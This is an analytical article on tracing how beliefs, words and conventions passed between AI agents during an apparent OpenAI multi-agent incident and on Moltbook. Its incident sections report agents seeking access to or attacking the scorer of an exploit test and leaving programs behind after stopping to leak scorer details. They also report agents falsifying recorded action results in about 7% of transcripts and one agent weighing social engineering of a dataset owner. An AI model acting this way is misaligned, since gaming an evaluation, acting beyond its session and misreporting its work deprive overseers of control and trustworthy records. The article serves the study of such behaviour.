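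With the larger set, the investigators could follow assignments. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave hundreds of tasks to others, who often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Assignments are easier to trace than reasons because they usually name a sender and a recipient. An agent can accept an assignment without learning the reason for it, just as a successor in the cold store can follow F5 without F3.

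### One belief and two words for it

The agents soon found a way to work out the flag without using the specified weakness. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, so they expected this method to fail. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the flag alone would have earned a perfect score.

The belief had a basis in *ExploitGym* (2026), which introduces the test. In the published test, an agent succeeds only if it submits the flag and a judge, also an agent, confirms from the transcript that it used the intended weakness. The agents' premise was therefore true of the published version, but they wrongly inferred that OpenAI was running the test in the same way.

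The agents called this kind of scorer "causal" because it would check how an agent had obtained the flag. An agent that had already seen the flag by the improper route was "poisoned", since the scorer would find the evidence in its transcript whatever it did afterwards. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein, a METR staff member who did not work on the investigation, saying that the agents developed "their own dialect".

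These words work as marker phrases, although nobody planted them. Both are ordinary words used with an unusual meaning, and neither appears in the passage of *ExploitGym* that describes the judge. An agent that knew only that passage could easily arrive at the belief but would be unlikely to choose the same words for it. Other agents also formed new words from them. One message described its recipient as "firstflagPOISONED", and in another the sender announced that it was still "UNPOISONED". A derived word is stronger evidence of contact than the original, because the agent that wrote it must have had the original in mind.

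Agents could use "poisoned" without any contact with each other, because in computer security "poison" can already mean planting altered data in a store that other programs use. At least one message on the board seems to use it in this sense, so a simple search for the word would mix the two senses. About 95% of the agents were also copies of one internal OpenAI model, and copies may favour the same metaphors. The combination of "causal" and "poisoned" in one message is a safer marker than either word alone.

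Even a perfect marker would show only where an agent got the word. An agent might read the paper, conclude that a scorer would examine its transcript, and then learn on the board that others called this "causal". It would have got the word from other agents, but not the belief. The agents' shared instructions also said that they would fail if they used any other approach, which alone could lead an agent to expect some kind of check.

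Because the transcripts include reasoning, their order can narrow down the possibilities:

| What the agent saw before it first stated the belief | Where the belief could have come from |
|---|---|
| Only its instructions | The instructions, or the model's general expectations |
| The instructions and the paper | Either of these, but not the board |
| The instructions and the board | The board, or an inference from the instructions |
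| The instructions, the paper and the board | Any of them |

Counting the agents in each row would at least show how common the belief was among those that had not yet seen the board. The cases in the last row would remain undecided, and there might be many of them. A message in the board's first hour cited the paper in support of a different claim about the flag, so some agents may have found the paper through the board. An agent could then have taken the reference from the board and worked out the belief for itself.

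A deletion chain could separate these routes, but it would require rerunning the event with a message removed. Researchers can't do this because OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and closed it to them.

### How arguments changed hands

Agents used the false belief as a premise in arguments with each other. Some agents on the board recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. One volunteer agreed and wrote, "We should obey collective." Later it tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent replied that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. While waiting, the volunteer wrote that seeing the flag early "lowers own value", and it seems to have decided to go ahead.

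A fragment seems to have passed from one agent to another, changed its wording and affected a decision, although the volunteer had agreed before it received the argument and may already have thought of itself as poisoned. The investigators also pieced the message together from two parts after leaving OpenAI, and they aren't certain that the parts belong together or that the volunteer went through with the experiment.

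In a shorter exchange, an agent stated a reason more firmly after another agent agreed with it. The first agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and wrote that this "could be seen" as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. It asked the board for consent or a veto, and another agent vetoed the email. The first agent then wrote that the plan "crosses" the social-engineering boundary, and it did not send the email. It had raised the concern itself, but it no longer expressed doubt after the other agent's verdict. Someone tracing the argument without the first agent's earlier reasoning would have credited all of it to the agent that vetoed the email.

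Agents dropped some beliefs when evidence contradicted them. Several agents found that their computing environment had unexpectedly reset, and an early theory was that a lack of memory had caused it. The theory fell out of favour after others reported resets with no heavy memory use. Another agent inferred that the resets came at regular intervals and predicted the next one, but others soon pointed out that the prediction had failed. The idea of a regular interval returned after two large waves of resets, when a different agent made a similar prediction and persuaded others to hurry their plans. The predicted wave did not arrive on time either.

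Agents never tested the belief about the scorer in a comparable way. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not report what the scorer had done. Some agents left programs behind to send information after they had stopped, but even the most successful revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The difference suggests that a false claim lasts longer when the agents that pass it on can't observe whether it is true. Two cases are too few to establish this, but an experimenter could test it by giving agents in some chains a way to check an inherited claim.

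One agent also coined the term RESETWATCH for news about the resets, and another later used it to name an automatic log. The term is a better marker than "poisoned" because its first use is known and agents are very unlikely to have come up with it independently. But it only names a topic, so an agent could use it whatever it believed had caused the resets.

### Conventions copied and invented twice

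The board's mailboxes provide the clearest evidence of both copying and independent invention. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages and called the directory a "mailbox", but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list of messages too crowded and created an "inbox". It reasoned that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. The investigators believe the second agent came up with the idea independently.

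The different names support this, but not conclusively. The earlier mailbox was in the crowded list that prompted the second agent's idea, so the agent may have had the mailbox's name in its context without mentioning it.

Copying is easier to establish. About eight hours after the first inbox appeared, another did, and seven minutes later a different agent looked at it and made its own. In its reasoning, this agent referred to the "new convention" and explained that a separate directory would be shorter to read than the main list. The log shows that the agent saw the existing inbox before making its own, and the agent itself named what it copied. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found.

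An agent's own account of where an idea came from can also be wrong. The agent that started the main board apparently thought others had discovered messaging at the same time, although many had started messaging after seeing its messages. It also didn't know that different agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier.

Late in the incident, agents began signing messages cryptographically after one had accidentally posted under another's name. Nineteen agents published keys in less than two and a half hours. But one agent saw that a message was signed and acted on it without checking the signature. It had picked up the habit of trusting signed messages without the check that makes them trustworthy, much as a chain of agents can keep a conclusion after losing its premises.

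Nobody knows where some of these habits began. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise message boards during training since at least May, and that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI also erased an earlier board on July 6. A practice that seems to start on July 8 may therefore have come from training. In that case, copies of one model would share it without exchanging messages.

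### Missing records and unreliable analysts

The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of these agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts are missing a small part, often because a reset erased it, and some end too early. One agent saw its own messages on the board but could no longer remember writing them. Agents also exchanged some information outside the board. If a transcript is missing the moment when an agent read a message, a tracer will mistake an inherited idea for an independent one.

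At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contain passages where an agent deliberately falsified the recorded result of an action. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. The log does not reliably show what happened in these passages.

The analysis has weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

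They warn that its summaries may make the agents look better coordinated than they were. That would put too many arrows in a lineage graph. An analysis agent also carried out the check on 100 messages, but that check is less vulnerable to this problem. A person can easily confirm that a particular action produced a particular message, while deciding whether a message changed another agent's mind requires interpretation.

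People can also misread the messages. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in a shared project and learned only on their third visit that it was part of two agents' names. Agents often seemed to understand messages that were too short for an outsider to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. If so, a few words could be enough for an agent to reconstruct an entire argument, most of which would not appear in the handoff.

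The investigators had an analysis agent classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. An agent could also want information about the scorer without believing that it reads transcripts. Because 97 of the 100 agents gave the same reason, few are left for comparison, so the figures can't show whether that reason made agents more likely to join.

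OpenAI limited the published account to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. Other researchers can't use the paraphrases to trace wording, because a word such as "likely" may be the agent's or the investigators'.

### Phrases and meanings on Moltbook

Moltbook is a public social network where AI agents write posts, comment on each other's posts and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's launch in late January to February 8.

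They followed phrases of one to five words. A phrase is active from the day of its first appearance to the day of its last. For each day t, they calculated

birth rate = phrases first seen on day t / phrases active on day t

death rate = phrases last seen on day t − 1 / phrases active on day t − 1

Birth rates for phrases were high at first, then fell and leveled off well above zero, and death rates also stayed above zero. The agents' vocabulary kept changing and did not settle on a common stock of phrases. The data cover less than two weeks, though, so a phrase that would have returned on February 10 counts as dead. Li and colleagues also removed posts that had appeared more than 1,000 times without variation, which removes spam but would also hide the most successful case of exact copying.

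The researchers measured meaning with sentence embeddings. The average embedding of a day's posts hardly changed after the first few days, while individual posts remained very different from each other. An average over thousands of posts is usually stable, so it can't show whether particular claims spread.

A more direct test looked at what happened after an agent commented on a post. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts that the agent wrote before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards:

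change = average similarity to the target afterwards − average similarity before

They repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day, to allow for topics that everyone was discussing. In both cases the changes centred on zero. They conclude that agents interact without influencing each other.

That conclusion is too broad to cover single fragments. If an agent repeats a claim from the target in one later post, and that post's similarity to the target is 0.7 instead of the usual 0.1, the average over 20 posts rises by only 0.03. The agent might also repeat or answer the claim in its comment on the target, but the test leaves comments out. The average author wrote only seven or eight posts, so if the test needs 20 on each side, it describes an unusually active minority.

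It isn't clear that the agents could have carried much from one post to the next. Li and colleagues list memory among the features of Moltbook's agents, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having no memory that lasts between sessions. If that is right, one would expect no lasting influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues also studied 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the links between comments and posts, so Moltbook may contain little reasoning for agents to inherit.

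It is also unclear which posts the agents wrote themselves. Li and colleagues state that no human users take part, but as Zerhoudi and colleagues explain, a person installs the Moltbook software on an agent and verifies the account. That person can also tell the agent what to post or write the text for it, and the result will look the same as a post the agent wrote on its own. Neither study's figures separate the two. If one person gives fifty agents the same slogan, a phrase count will show fifty agents using it, although none of them took it from another.

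Moltbook's own instructions create a similar difficulty. By default, agents fetch a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and follow it. The instructions encourage them to "be the friend who shows up". If that phrase appeared in a thousand posts, the instructions would be the most likely source. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced sudden changes in the number of posts and comments to changes in these files. Anyone looking for phrases that agents took from each other would need every version of the instructions and would first have to exclude their wording.

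### Combining the records with an experiment

The OpenAI incident produced behavior that an experimenter would probably not have thought to include. Agents recruited volunteers, asked each other for a veto and invented the same convention twice. The incident also shows how many agents had access to a message and what else they had read, but only an experiment can show what would have happened without the message.

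For the scorer belief, such an experiment could use a harmless puzzle with the same published scoring rules. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident and is still available. The researcher would give some copies the paper, some a message calling the scorer causal, some both and some neither, and then count how many state that the scorer will read their transcript. These results are invented:

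| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| No paper | 20% | 60% |
| Paper | 70% | 75% |

The message raises the share of agents that hold the belief by 40 percentage points among agents without the paper, but by only 5 among agents that have it. The real transcripts could show what proportion of agents had read the paper before they saw the board. If 80% had, the message would account for the belief in a net 12 of every 100 agents (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40), even if all 100 called the scorer "causal". This estimate would still assume that the internal model, which made up most of the group, responds to the paper and the message as GPT-5.6 Sol does.
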